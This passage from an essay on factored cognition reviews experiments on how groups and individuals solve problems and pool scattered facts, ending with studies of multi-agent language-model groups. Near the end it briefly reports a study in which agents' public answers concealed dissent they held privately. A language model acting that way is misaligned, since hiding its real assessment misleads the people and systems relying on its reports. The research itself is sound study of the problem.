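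Two further experiments, with 24 students each, varied the number of rules. Because longer puzzles need more moves, Zhang divides each time by the number of moves in the shortest solution. Students took 21.5 seconds per necessary move when they had to memorise three rules, and 9.0 seconds when the objects enforced rules 2 and 3. Adding a fourth rule, which forbade certain combinations of objects, raised the 9.0 seconds to 12.5. When students had to memorise the fourth rule, their time of 18.5 seconds was not reliably different from the earlier 21.5. Zhang and Norman suspected that these students were too busy remembering the rules to plan, so they mostly made whatever moves the rules allowed. If so, long written instructions could also leave a context-limited worker with little capacity to think about the problem.

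In the last experiment, 36 students each played three of nine versions of the puzzle, memorising the same three rules each time. The versions differed in whether players had to read the puzzle's state from the positions, sizes or colours of objects. Students were generally faster and made fewer errors when they could use position. The layout of notes can therefore make a problem easier or harder even when the notes don't reduce the number of rules to remember.

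### Why a drawing can be easier to use than a text

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon (1987) tried to explain such differences by working through problems step by step, as a computer program might. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if the same inferences are quick and easy to make from both. A drawing and a text can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

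One of their examples is a pulley problem. A weight hangs from a rope that runs up over pulley A and down to a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. The second weight also hangs from pulley C. How heavy must the second weight be for everything to stay still?

If the first weight is 1, the rope over pulley A pulls down with a force of 1 on each side, so pulley A pulls on its own rope with a force of 2. That rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, with a total force of 4. Pulley C therefore pulls on the second weight with a force of 4 and the first rope pulls on it with a force of 1, so it must weigh 5.

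The arithmetic is easy, but the right facts are hard to find in the description. Larkin and Simon turned the description into a list of 25 short statements and imagined a solver who searches it in order for the facts needed at each of seven steps. The solver has to consider 138 items in all, counting repeats. In a drawing, the facts for each step are in the same place or next to each other, so the solver can follow the ropes and never has more than two places to look next. The figure of 138 depends on the assumed search method, since nobody measured how people read the list. But it shows how a worker can spend much of her 15 minutes searching a text that contains everything she needs.

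A drawing can also show things that are not in the text. Someone who reads that a line crosses two parallel lines has to work out that this creates eight angles, and which of them are equal. Once she draws the lines, she can see the angles and compare them. In a question tree, a worker can easily fail to pass on a fact like this because she has never put it into words.

Physicists use some diagrams to divide a problem. Suppose an engine pulls two railway cars. The standard method is to draw each car separately with all the forces that act on it, and write one equation for each drawing. Someone who knew some physics could write either equation without seeing the other car. But to combine the equations into an answer, somebody has to know that the cars speed up together and pull on each other equally hard. Larkin and Simon note that beginners often put a force in the wrong drawing. A worker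 given such a drawing could do everything correctly and still return the wrong equation.

Larkin and Simon warn that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it, and that a solver often also needs to know how to draw a good one. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but students who don't know how to reason from a diagram would gain little from drawing one.

### Moving things in order to think

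People also rearrange things to help themselves think. In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns and slides each one to fit the gaps below. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that players move pieces to help decide where they should go, as well as to put them there. For example, a player can turn a piece to see whether it fits a gap instead of imagining it turned. Kirsh and Maglio call a move that simplifies the thinking an epistemic action, and one that brings the player closer to the goal a pragmatic action.

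Their evidence came partly from recorded keystrokes. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, another report on Tetris, used data from more than 30 people playing six games, and from perception tests in which some of them saw images very briefly. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, followed people as they learned the game. The learners became faster, but they also undid a growing share of their moves. If skill meant making fewer unnecessary moves, one would expect that share to shrink.

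This is consistent with good players moving pieces to get information, but there are other explanations. For example, fast players may change their minds more often because they have time to. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, also questions whether the distinction between the two kinds of action is useful, because they overlap so much. For instance, a single turn can make a piece easier to recognise and also bring it closer to its final position.

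Kirsh (1999) notes in *Distributed Cognition, Coordination and Environment Design* that people count better if they point at the objects or say the numbers aloud, especially when someone interrupts them. He argues that designers should make such actions easier, as well as the actions that directly advance a task.

Workers in a question tree can also explore, by opening a pointer or asking a sub-question. But a Tetris player who turns a piece sees the result almost at once and can decide what to try next without explaining why. A worker in a question tree has to put her question into words, use part of her budget on it, and rely on an answer from someone who can't see what she is trying to do.

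### What the user no longer knows

After the coffee game, Zhang and Norman asked the students to state the rules that the cups had enforced. Few could, although they had just followed these rules without a mistake, as nobody had told them what the rules were. Someone who follows a rule without knowing it can't teach it to others and may not notice when it no longer suits the task.

Hutchins writes that people become good at the skills they use with an artifact, while the skills it replaces may decline. His short entry doesn't measure this decline. Such a decline would matter most when the artifact fails, as when the sailors lost their gyrocompass.

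The students with the coffee cups could do without two of the rules, but they could still see the whole puzzle and a picture of the goal. The experiment shows that a good representation can reduce what a person has to know, but it doesn't test whether several people can each solve part of a problem. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to hand over. The legal moves depend only on where the objects are now, so a stranger could take over after any move without learning what had happened before. This matters when interpreting experiments in which AI agents solve the same puzzle in small pieces, because someone who takes over a half-finished investigation usually needs to know which ideas have already failed and why.

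### Who designs the representation

Zhang and Norman could build the rules into the cups because they already understood the puzzle. They had mapped all 27 possible arrangements of the three objects and knew which moves each rule allowed. To enforce the fourth rule, they chose cups whose tops and bottoms prevented the largest and smallest from standing on each other. The students benefited from this work without repeating it. In a question tree, as with the speed card, one of the workers would have to do this work.

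Even experts can design a representation badly if they don't know how people use the old one. When manufacturers introduced digital cockpit displays, they replaced the round airspeed dial with a display called a tape. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, report that this removed features pilots had relied on to judge their speed by eye. They blame the loss on the lack of a good method for finding out how pilots used the dial. The designers of a later airliner, the Boeing 737-700, put a copy of the old round dial on the screen. Hollan and colleagues thought this was probably better than a tape, but they give no measurements of how pilots performed with either.

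Users can sometimes improve a representation themselves, as pilots did when they found a use for the width of the salmon bug. Hutchins lists other cases in which people used objects in ways the designers hadn't planned. Student bartenders learned to keep track of an order for several drinks by the shapes and positions of the glasses on the bar. Dairy workers used the layout of the delivery cases when filling orders. Medieval sailors worked out tide times in major ports from the marks on a compass card.

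Like the sailors without a gyrocompass, these people managed without a designer who understood the whole task, which is again encouraging for Ought. But the bartender knows the drinks, remembers the customers and can see at once whether her system is working. She also lines up the glasses mainly for herself, and a stranger who took over could use them only if he knew which drink goes in which glass.

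## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

In 1932, the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave groups and individuals a three-disc version of the Tower of Hanoi and two river-crossing puzzles. The groups solved 53% of the puzzles and the individuals solved 8%. Shaw suggested that the groups did better because their members interacted. But a group of four has four chances of including someone who would have solved the puzzle alone, so groups could do better even if talking didn't help.

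### The chance that somebody can solve it

Suppose each person has a 40% chance of solving a puzzle. The chance that three people working separately all fail is 0.6^3, or 21.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78.4%. If groups of three solve the puzzle 70% of the time, they do much better than the average person but worse than three people who never meet. In general, if one person succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of k people contains at least one solver is:

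1 − (1 − p)^k

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to re-examine Shaw's comparison of five groups of four with 21 individuals. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. Three of the 21 individuals solved it, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups of four would contain a solver. Three of the five groups solved it, a difference from the prediction that could easily be due to chance. The Tower of Hanoi results also fit the formula, with two of the 21 individuals and two of the five groups solving it. Only the missionaries and cannibals puzzle didn't fit, because three groups solved it and no individual did. With just five groups, however, the comparison could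 have detected only a very large benefit from talking.

Lorge and Solomon also considered what would happen if a puzzle had two stages and different members could solve different stages. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. A group of four will include someone who can do both about 48% of the time. Another 13% of the time, no member can do both, but one can do the first stage and another can do the second. If members pool their abilities, the group succeeds 61% of the time, close to what Shaw's groups achieved on the husbands puzzle.

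In that 13% of cases, the group solves a puzzle that none of its members could have solved alone, which is what Ought hopes a question tree can do. But Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit Shaw's results, so the fit is weak evidence that her groups worked this way. They proposed a better test, which was to tell the people who failed the first stage its solution as a fact and see how many could finish. This would have been a small experiment in factored cognition, but they didn't run it. They also thought the two stages of the husbands puzzle were very unequal in difficulty, because the hard part is realising that a boat with room for three should carry only one couple, and the rest is repetitive.

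### Ideas lost while waiting to speak

The formula suits puzzles with one right answer. When the aim is to produce many ideas, the natural baseline is a nominal group, meaning people who work alone and whose ideas are then pooled. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, had claimed that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as on their own. Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block tested this at Yale in 1958 with 12 groups of four and 48 individuals, whom they sorted into 12 nominal groups. One question was what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb on each hand. After the experimenters removed duplicates, the nominal groups had nearly twice as many ideas as the real ones.

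In a series of experiments published in 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe investigated why people brainstorming in a group produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. They found that little of the loss came from people leaving the work to others or keeping quiet for fear of criticism. In one experiment, participants sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was talking. Those who could speak only when nobody else was talking produced at most about half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked, even when they couldn't hear the others. Diehl and Stroebe concluded that most of the loss came from waiting for a turn, perhaps because people forget ideas or decide not to mention them.

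This is good evidence that isolation can help, since workers in a question tree never have to wait for someone else to stop talking. However, the ideas in a list barely depend on each other. The twentieth use for a thumb is no worse if the person who thought of it hasn't seen the other nineteen, and nobody in these experiments had to turn the list into a plan.

### How a group can beat its best member

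The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin found a task on which groups do better than the best of the same number of people working alone. In his letters-to-numbers problems, the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order. In each round, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + D, and receive the answer in letters. They then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few rounds as possible.

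An invented example shows how partial insights can combine. One member notices that the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the group asks for the sum of all ten letters. If the answer is GC, then G is 4 and C is 5. Another member sees that C + C must be 10, so asking for that sum reveals the letters for 1 and 0. The group has found four letters with two sums. The second member's idea would have been useless without the first member's, since nobody would have known which letter was 5.

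In 2006, Laughlin and three colleagues compared individuals with groups of two to five people. Groups of three or more needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of individuals, which is a demanding comparison because the experimenters picked the best individual after seeing how everyone had done. These groups also proposed more complicated sums. Pairs did not beat the better of two individuals, and a fourth or fifth member gave no reliable further advantage.

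Laughlin attributed much of the difference between tasks to whether a member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. Demonstrating it requires the members to share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and to have enough information. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who has it must have the time and motivation to explain it. Anyone who can add can check that C is 5, but it is much harder to demonstrate which of two job candidates will do better.

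Groups don't outperform the best individuals on every task. In the experiments in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups had to find a general rule from examples, and with enough time they did as well as the best individuals but no better. One likely reason is that examples can rule out a wrong rule but can't prove the right one. As the groups received more information, they proposed more rules that no member had suggested alone, but very few of these were correct. Combining ideas therefore seems to help mainly when people can tell which combinations are good.

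The letters-to-numbers experiments are encouraging for factored cognition in one way, because someone who receives a demonstrable answer can check it before using it. But all the group members could see every sum and result, so they could recognise which insights fitted together without anyone having to ask for them.

### Confidence in place of proof

Working with a partner can also help when neither person can prove their answer is right. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues reported in 2010 that pairs could detect a faint visual signal better than the better partner could alone. *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes the procedure, in which two people sat in a dark room at separate screens. Both screens showed the same two displays of six striped patches for 85 milliseconds each. In one display, one patch had slightly stronger contrast than the others, and each person first chose alone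 which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and agreed on an answer.

Bahrami and his colleagues explained the advantage by assuming that partners tell each other how confident they are, and follow whichever of them has better reason to be sure. They measured each person's sensitivity, which is high if even a small difference in contrast greatly improves the person's answers. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the resulting formula, where s₁ and s₂ are the partners' sensitivities:

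sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

If the partners have sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.27, so the pair does better than either partner alone. If they have sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is 0.92, so the stronger partner would do better alone. The pair gains only if the weaker partner has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity, because below that the weaker partner's confidence is too misleading.

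*Does interaction matter?* cites a finding that always taking the more confident partner's answer can give the same kind of advantage without any interaction. A question tree could use this rule by asking two isolated workers the same question and having each report a confidence with the answer. However, the rule works only if more confident answers are more often right. This may be true of two people looking at the same patches, but two workers who have both misunderstood a question could be confidently wrong.

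### When coordination is worth its cost

Most of the experiments so far used one kind of problem at a time, which makes it hard to tell why some favour groups. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues varied the difficulty of a single kind of problem. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and there were rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". An easy problem had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. More rules make the assignments more interdependent, because moving one student to a better room may force others to move.

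Almaatouq and his colleagues first tested 1,200 people working alone. Later, 196 groups of three and 234 individuals had up to ten minutes for each of five new problems. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. The researchers then drew random sets of three people who had worked alone, and compared the groups with one person from each set, chosen either at random or for having earlier scored highest, finished fastest or earned the most points per minute.

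The groups' plans were better than a random individual's and slightly worse than those of the person with the highest earlier score. Groups were slower than the fast individuals on the easiest problems, but on the hardest they were as fast as the fastest and earned more points per minute than any of the selected individuals.

Almaatouq and colleagues used a record of every move to measure how groups and individuals spent their time. Groups spent extra time trying further plans after they had found their best one, and agreeing to submit. This extra time stayed roughly constant as problems got harder, while the time groups saved in finding a good plan grew, and on hard problems they saved more time than they lost. *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small*, in Scientific American, claims that process losses build up exponentially as tasks become more complex and teams become larger.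 Almaatouq's results conflict with the claim about complexity, but they don't test the claim about team size because every group had three members.

Points per minute measures time on the clock rather than total labour. Suppose one person takes six minutes to produce a plan worth 85 points, and a group of three produces an equally good one in five. The group earns 17 points a minute and the individual about 14. The group has used 15 minutes of labour and the individual only six, so the individual costs less for someone who pays by the hour.

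Choosing the best individual by earlier results also makes the comparison easier for groups than Laughlin's was. Since a computer can score each plan, three people could work separately and submit only the best of their three plans. That plan would be at least as good as the plan of any one of them chosen in advance, so the groups would probably have fallen further short in quality. The groups also lost quality by failing to submit their best plan 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and his colleagues suggest software that saves the best plan found so far, which should be easy to add to a question tree if its answers can be scored.

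Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2023), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, reached a less favourable conclusion about working together on complex tasks. Participants classified wildlife photographs from a national park in Mozambique by saying whether there was an animal, counting the animals, describing their behaviour, looking for young, and choosing a species from 52 options. Each participant trained alone for 30 minutes, either on a mixture of animals or on the antelopes that would appear in the test. They then worked for 45 minutes, either alone or in pairs that had to agree on every answer.

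On every task except naming the species, pairs and individuals were about equally accurate. When naming the species, pairs in which only one partner had trained on antelopes improved their accuracy by 37% more than individuals with general training. But pairs of antelope specialists improved by only 24%, compared with 41% for specialists working alone. Specialists therefore helped less trained partners but not each other. Individuals were also faster. Among people with general training, individuals classified 0.78 more pictures a minute than pairs. Since a pair uses twice the labour, its disadvantage per person was even larger.

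These results conflict less with Almaatouq's than the papers' titles suggest, because the two teams meant different things by complexity. Straub and his colleagues called a task complex when people had to take in many visual details at once. Their pairs had to decide on each picture together, and only one partner entered the answers, so they couldn't split the work. In Almaatouq's groups, one member could move students on one floor while another looked for a conflict elsewhere. His team found some evidence that dividing the work helped groups, but their experiment couldn't separate this from other explanations, such as groups being more willing to accept a plan that was good enough.

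Straub and colleagues also suggest that partners may weigh their opinions equally even when one knows more, or that the more confident partner may prevail even when wrong. Either would undermine the confidence sharing that Bahrami's model requires. The short session may have made either problem worse by leaving little time for discussion.

### Thirty-two people and a typhoon

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, studied 47 teams of one to 32 people. The larger teams could show what happens when dozens of people share a job, which pairs and groups of three cannot. Each team had an hour to read 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012, find reports of damage, and put each event on a map. The workers came from an online job site and were paid more if their team did well, but nobody told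 them how to organise themselves.

The researchers scored each map against a checked list of 49 events. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and wrong reports. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a team's reports that are right, and recall, the share of the 49 events that the team finds, so it is high only when both are high.

Larger teams made better maps, although each extra hour of labour seemed to add less than the one before. Members of the largest teams each put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also spent less time classifying events, which was hard, and more time discarding irrelevant messages, which was easy. This favours small teams if the aim is to get the most from each hour of labour.

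Mao and colleagues then built nominal groups by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. Small nominal groups usually beat real teams of the same size. The nominal groups' scores peaked at about eight hours of total labour and then fell. With 16 or more people, the real teams averaged 0.535, compared with 0.348 for the nominal groups.

The real teams' apparent advantage on large jobs depends on how the researchers pooled the individuals' reports. The pooled individuals consistently had higher recall than the real teams, meaning they found more of the damage. They scored lower because their mistakes were pooled too, and nobody removed them. In an invented example, a team files 45 reports, of which 25 are right, and scores 0.53, while a pool of individuals files 140, of which 35 are right, and scores 0.37. If one more person deleted 80 of the pool's 105 wrong reports without losing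 any right ones, its score would rise to 0.64.

In a question tree, the worker who asks a sub-question also judges the answers, and so would act as an editor. The comparison therefore shows that unfiltered contributions from isolated workers become less useful as the number of workers grows, but not that isolated workers with a good editor would lose to a team. But an editor would need time, and might not be able to recognise a wrong report without reading the original messages.

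The largest teams also did about as well in an hour as a group of 18 to 32 volunteers had done in twelve hours during the real disaster. But the list of 49 events came from what the experimental teams had found, so the volunteers got no credit for damage that only they had noticed.

The diminishing returns, at least, also appear outside the laboratory. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) examined more than 1.5 million scientific publications that responded to crises, and found that measured impact rose with the number of authors, but by less and less as teams grew. The rate differed between crises. This correlation doesn't show what adding an author would do, because well-funded projects may attract both more authors and more attention.

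### Strangers with less than an hour

Most of these groups met only once, for under an hour. They had little time to learn who was good at what, and no chance to change how they divided the work from one day to the next. Mao and his colleagues had expected specialisation to help more than it did, and thought an hour might have been too short. The volunteers who mapped real disasters began without fixed roles and developed specialised teams over many deployments. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much a group would gain from becoming more like a ship's crew, or whether it would still lose as much time reaching agreement after a month together.

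Short experiments that end when the group hands in its answer also don't measure what members learn from each other and use later. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* reports that members of groups that outperformed their best member also gained the most in their own decision-making. A worker who leaves for good after 15 minutes would take that benefit with them.

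Like the participants in these experiments, Ought's workers would be strangers with very little time, so in these respects the experiments resemble a question tree more closely than the field studies do. However, nearly every participant could see the whole problem. Groups often lost time talking and reaching agreement, which is a reason to let people work apart, but not to show each of them only one dormitory room or one letter of the code.

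## Experiments on groups that fail to pool what their members know

A group can also decide badly when its members together have all the facts they need. Suppose three friends are choosing between two flats. All three know that the first is cheap and near a station. One also knows that it is damp, another that the neighbours are noisy, and the third that the landlord is about to raise the rent. If they talk only about the price and the station, they will take the wrong flat. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a decision whose best option becomes clear only when members combine the different facts they hold.

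Hidden-profile experiments resemble factored cognition more closely than most group experiments do, because each member sees only part of the evidence. But all the members know what the group has to decide, while many workers in a question tree would not know the overall question.

### Three candidates for student president

Stasser and Titus reported the original experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Students read about three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose the best one. Other students had already rated each fact as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When everyone read all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

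In another 21 groups, each student read only some of the facts. Every member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, which no other member read. Each also read all of B's good points and one of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had every fact about every candidate. Only 24% of these groups chose A. Support for B rose during the discussion, from 61% of students to 75%.

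Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start. In a third set of groups, they therefore gave half the members facts that would lead them to prefer B and the other half facts that would lead them to prefer C. Only 12% of those groups chose A.

The instructions warned students that other members might have different information, so they had some reason to look for missing facts. However, nobody could prove that A was the best candidate. He was the best only in that he had more of the qualities students valued, and 17% of the groups with all the facts chose someone else.

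These groups did badly even though they had almost no process loss in the usual sense. *Process gains in group decision making* measures a group's potential on a hidden profile by the average quality of its members' decisions before they talk. In the second set of groups, 25% of members preferred A beforehand and 24% of groups chose him. Talking made little difference, although it was meant to combine what the members knew.

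### Why widely known facts dominate

Stasser and Titus explained the result with a sampling model. People rarely mention everything they know, and a fact that several people know has several chances to come up. If n members know a fact and each independently mentions it with probability p, the chance that the group hears it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the formula that gave the chance of a group containing somebody who can solve a puzzle. If p is 0.3, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Applying these chances to the second set of groups gives the following averages:

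| Facts | Total | Read by each member | Expected to come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, about A | 8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Bad, about A | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Good, about B | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Bad, about B | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |

The discussion would therefore make B look better than A, even if everyone were honest and impartial. A larger group would make this bias worse. In a group of eight, a fact known to everyone would come up 94% of the time, while a fact known to one person would still come up only 30% of the time.

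The model also assumes that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. The students' memories fit this assumption. After the discussion, members of the groups with scattered facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points. They did not remember more of the winner's bad points, which other members could have told them.

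### Early favourites and biased weighing

A simpler explanation is that members find out which option most of them like and settle on it. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, when at least three of the four members began with the same favourite, that candidate won in 30 of 31 groups. A quick vote would have produced almost the same decisions. But early favourites would also win under the sampling model, so this result fits both explanations.

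Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found evidence that the content of the discussion matters too. Groups of three were asked to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the facts that only some members knew they discussed. More careful groups may have both discussed more facts and weighed them better.

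In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the worse option most of the time even though researchers gave all the members the same preferences and paid them for good choices. This suggests that different goals and indifference to the result don't fully explain why members withhold facts.

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested people individually. Each participant received part of the information about some job candidates and then read a record of a discussion in which the group members exchanged all the facts. Participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile, even though nobody could withhold information and there was no majority to join. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt argue that people judge new facts in a way that suits the preference they already have. For example, someone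 who prefers candidate B may decide that candidate A's experience abroad is irrelevant to the job.

Repetition may add to the problem. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to discount an argument they have heard several times. If three people say that candidate B is friendly, a listener may treat this as three reasons to choose him.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. If the only problem were that facts don't come up, having everyone read out their notes would be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment suggests that the person who combines the facts should also not already favour one option. A question tree could arrange this by sending all the answers to a new worker who has seen none of them, as Ought's rule about short contributions would require anyway.

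### Dissent, expert roles and a problem with an answer

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, revisited the idea that disagreement might help. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate, and groups whose members disagreed did better. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. Seven of their groups with scattered facts chose A, the best candidate, and each included at least two members who preferred him from the start.

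If nobody disagrees, a group can appoint someone to do so. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, according to the paper.

Members could also share more if they knew which of their facts the others lacked. The psychologists Dennis Stewart and Garold Stasser tested this in the 1990s by assigning expert roles, so that everyone knew which member had extra information about which option. The groups then brought up more of the facts that only one person knew. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a psychology blog post, summarises a research review that also recommends making members aware of each other. Knowledge of who knows what is part of what psychologists call transactive memory. The researchers could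 assign the roles because they had distributed the facts themselves. A worker who gives each helper a different chapter of a book could also tell them who has which chapter, but she wouldn't know which chapter contained the important fact.

How a group understands its task also affects whether it finds the right answer. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave students a murder mystery to discuss. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and others believed they didn't. The first groups found the murderer more often, probably because they kept looking for clues instead of settling for an opinion. This fits Laughlin's finding that groups do well when a member can demonstrate the right answer.

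### The results of many studies together

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered than when every member had them all. If this figure compares odds, as is common for yes-or-no outcomes, the success rates differ by less than a factor of eight. For example, success rates of 80% and 33% mean odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 2, which differ by a factor of eight. Larger groups typically talked for longer, but spent a greater share of the discussion on facts that everyone knew.

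*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of nearly 4,800 groups, not all of which involved hidden profiles. The correlation between sharing information and performing well was 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. It was 0.50 when sharing meant discussing facts that only one member knew, and 0.32 when it meant talking openly in general. What a team talks about therefore seems to matter more than how freely it talks, although the two sets of studies also used different methods.

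Teams shared more when the task had a demonstrable answer (0.45), when somebody had structured the discussion (0.41), and when members cooperated (0.57). They also shared more when members resembled each other and when more members could have found the right answer on their own. This is unfortunate, because teams whose members know different things have the most to gain from sharing. It is also another reason to value the overlapping knowledge that Hutchins and Seifert observed on ships.

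### A facilitator who doesn't know the answer

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which facts are missing. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI language model could help without this knowledge. They asked 138 groups of three to discuss three candidates for a university post by text chat and choose the best one. Everyone knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member had two more that the others lacked. The model followed the chat but had no information about the candidates beyond what the members wrote. It could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue against an emerging choice.

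All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the model and 56.5% of groups with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, or 28%, close to the 30% in the example above. When the model wrote to the whole group, the average rose to 2.3, so most of these facts still didn't come up. When it wrote privately, the average was 1.9, and the difference from groups without help could be due to chance. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from sharing, because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members agreed, and the model made groups more likely to agree. Without the model, some of the groups it helped might have had two members who were right and one who wasn't.

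### Groups of language models

Language models can act as group members as well as advisers. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for testing groups of AI agents.

In one of them, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. Everyone knows that West City and East Town are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one of these facts:

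- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts imply that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. The villagers should therefore drive to North Hill. But someone who knows only about the fire has no particular reason to connect it with the tunnel.

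Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from experiments on people, and had the language model GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's share. They then tested 15 models, making up each group from copies of the same model. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in a group. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

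Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat:

| | Scattered facts, before discussion | Scattered facts, after discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the facts, but they were better at combining facts scattered across a group. For people, discussion closed about 54% of the performance gap between having some of the facts and having all of them, compared with about 31% for the agents.

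The instructions limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other agents had different facts, which probably made the tasks harder. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that others had different facts, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. When they told the agents to share everything, it rose to 46.7%.

To find out whether the agents had trouble sharing facts or using them, Li and colleagues attached all of each agent's information to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. These agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, unlike the people who read Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's discussion record. If agents can weigh new facts without sticking with an early preference, a question tree of AI workers may avoid one of the problems of human groups.

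Larger groups generally did worse. Groups of three were right 51.4% of the time and groups of seven 2.3%, although groups of six did better than groups of five. There were only five tasks for each size above four. Larger groups also had more facts to share, because each agent held one that the group needed. In Steiner's terms, this makes sharing a conjunctive task. If each fact independently had an 80% chance of coming up, all three facts would come up 51% of the time and all seven only 21%.

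As with people, dissent sometimes helped. Instructing one agent to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Agents may also hide disagreement they already have. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents gave a private answer and a public one in each round, and discussion helped less when the public answers concealed dissent.

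A simple procedure worked better, and it didn't require agents to know which facts the others lacked. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts that seemed relevant and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0%, and the accuracy of two Gemini models from below 20% to above 70%.

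### Choosing whom to ask

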